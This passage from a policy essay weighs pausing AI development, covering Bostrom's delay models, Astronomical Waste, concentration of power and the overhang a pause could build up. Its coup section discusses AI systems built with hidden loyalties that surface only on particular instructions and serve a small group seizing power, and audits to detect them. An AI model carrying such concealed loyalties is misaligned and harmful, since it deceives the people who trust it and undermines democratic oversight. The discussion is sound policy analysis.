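In more detailed versions of his models, Bostrom assumes that safety researchers will learn fastest once they can study a system that is ready to launch. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. This approach counts against a halt now, but it works only if somebody can stop a finished system from being deployed. A company with a rival three months behind could not wait two years on its own. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular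 policy.

Delay would also do much less harm under a narrow restriction, such as leaving a few virology papers out of the training data, than under a long ban on all large training runs.

**Future people.** The best reply comes from Bostrom's own earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which he considered how many people might live if humanity spread beyond Earth. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose only a tiny part of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, developers in the example should keep waiting after the risk reaches 3.4%, because another six months of research would lower it to 2.4%.

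The two papers are consistent. The 2003 paper already said that someone who cared only about existing people would have to give more weight to speed. Many people reject the idea that preventing someone from existing is a loss comparable to a death, and for them the 10-million-year figure has little force. Waiting may also be dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that a safe superintelligence could protect people from other threats, such as engineered pathogens. Delay therefore tends to reduce the total risk only if AI accounts for a large part of it.

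In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom also misjudges what living people want. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but people clearly care about more than the length of their own lives. He criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

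Different people would also choose different launch dates. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more. An ageing executive who hoped to live for centuries would therefore have a personal reason to hurry, even without a financial one.

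### Power over a forbidden capability

A government that forbids a capability can exempt itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government project might monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, which would in effect ban such training everywhere else. Bostrom worries that a pause with an exception for national security would move AI development into the military, where it would be less open and a coup would be more likely.

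Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI systems that could do such people's work would remove that obstacle. Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* identifies three dangers:

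- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into a system that other people trust.
- A few people could have exclusive access to systems that are better than any human at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

It argues that heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy. If only a government project could legally build the strongest systems, the third danger would be hard to avoid.

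Even without a coup, officials could use their power over approvals to punish companies they dislike. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying sign of control over what companies can share. They fear that a narrow restriction would gradually lead to officials controlling what people may publish.

Power can also concentrate when capabilities are unrestricted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that leading companies' advantages in data and computing power reinforce one another, and that control by companies or states could leave individuals with less say over their lives. A company could also keep its best system for internal use for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a developer could gain power this way unnoticed and use it against an elected government. Publishing every model would spread power more widely,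 but it would also arm criminals. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes, neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe.

Several safeguards would make abuse harder for officials and companies. The most important is probably that whoever can forbid a capability should not also own it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up largely because those jobs conflicted. For the same reason, an AI regulator should not run an AI laboratory, and any limit it sets should apply to the government's own projects. If the armed forces need an exception, the legislature should approve it for a fixed period.

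*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes oversight bodies that can subpoena documents, and public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens do not depend entirely on companies. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A legislature or court with its own access could check what a ministry or company told it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend audits for secret loyalties. Auditors would need the training records, since a hidden loyalty might affect a model's behavior only when the model received a particular instruction.

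These measures create risks of their own. Each additional organisation with access gives thieves another target, and the people who appoint the auditors gain influence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders might use the fear of a coup to put their own allies in charge of AI laboratories. Giving both parties in the legislature a share of the appointments would reduce that risk.

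Slowing AI development does not have to concentrate it in a few companies or countries. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Doing both makes sense, although a regulator would have more developers to watch.

### What builds up during a pause

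Some opponents of a pause argue that it would only postpone progress and then release it all at once. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, and when the pause ended, developers could use all of them. AI researchers call this accumulation an "overhang". Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems and learn from them.

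Suppose that the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year, and that better methods also triple what developers can do with each operation. Effective computing power then grows ninefold a year, so after a two-year pause, the next training run could use 81 times as much as the last one. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level more gradually, through a series of models that people could have tested and adapted to.

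The jump would be largest if a pause stopped only training, lasted for years and ended all at once. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could cause such a jump because it would leave chip purchases and small experiments legal. Companies would still want chips to run their existing models for customers, and could later use them for training. A short pause would build up a much smaller backlog. At a ninefold yearly rate, the backlog from OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have been about 9%.

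A pause would cause less of a jump if it also slowed the supply of chips and new methods. Investors might buy fewer chips if they could not expect a more capable model for years. Researchers would find it harder to develop methods that need large experiments. A government could deliberately restrict both chips and research, but that would require much more control over companies and researchers, which would increase the danger of concentrated power.

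Ending the pause gradually would avoid the sudden jump without requiring those extra controls. Regulators could raise the limit in steps and require tests after each one. If they allowed a ninefold gain every six months, twice the old speed, developers would return to the old trend after two years. If they allowed only the old speed, developers would stay two years behind it. Regulators would have to measure improvements in methods as well as the number of operations, and resist companies that wanted to use all their idle chips immediately. The overhang argument is therefore a weak reason to reject a pause altogether, though it is a good reason to plan how the pause will end before it begins.

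The two sides also disagree about how useful the extra time would be. Safety researchers would have two more years, but only weaker systems to study. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most from the final system, two years of work before it exists would be much less useful than two years afterwards.

### What would change each side's mind

If Anthropic's forecast is right, open-weight models with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview may appear in the coming months, and they would directly test the resilience argument. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the internet suggests that attacks would rise sharply, then fall as defenders used the same tools. If hospitals and power companies were still suffering more damage than before after a year or two of serious investment in defense, supporters of resilience would have reason to accept limits on the next generation of models. If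 the damage soon fell back to the level of ordinary cybercrime, supporters of restrictions should admit that they had underestimated defenders. Neither result would be much evidence about superintelligence, because hospitals can recover from hacking but the harm from superintelligence might be irreversible.

Both sides of the debate over delay should care about how quickly the risk is falling. People who want to hurry should become more patient if independent tests show that each year of safety work makes new systems much less likely to escape control, and people who want to wait should reconsider if several years of research on existing systems bring no improvement. Medical progress matters too. If specialised AI systems soon produced treatments that slowed ageing, people could wait for a safer superintelligence without giving up their own chance to benefit. If only the most general models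 led to new cures, a broad pause would look more harmful. But measurements could not settle how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist.

People who fear state control should be reassured if a regulator refused a government project on the same grounds it applies to private ones, published its reasons and lost some appeals in court. Supporters of regulation should worry more if officials repeatedly approved their political allies' models faster than others with similar test results. Opponents should worry more about companies if a developer secretly kept a far more capable system for its own use, or refused to let outsiders check whose instructions the system followed.

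The halts so far have been too short to test the overhang argument. A pause of a year or more would provide better evidence, especially if researchers tracked chip purchases and progress in small models during it. If investment continued at the same pace and the first models after the pause showed several years' worth of new abilities at once, supporters of pauses would have to restrict chips as well or insist on a gradual restart. If chip purchases fell and progress resumed at its old pace, opponents would lose this objection.
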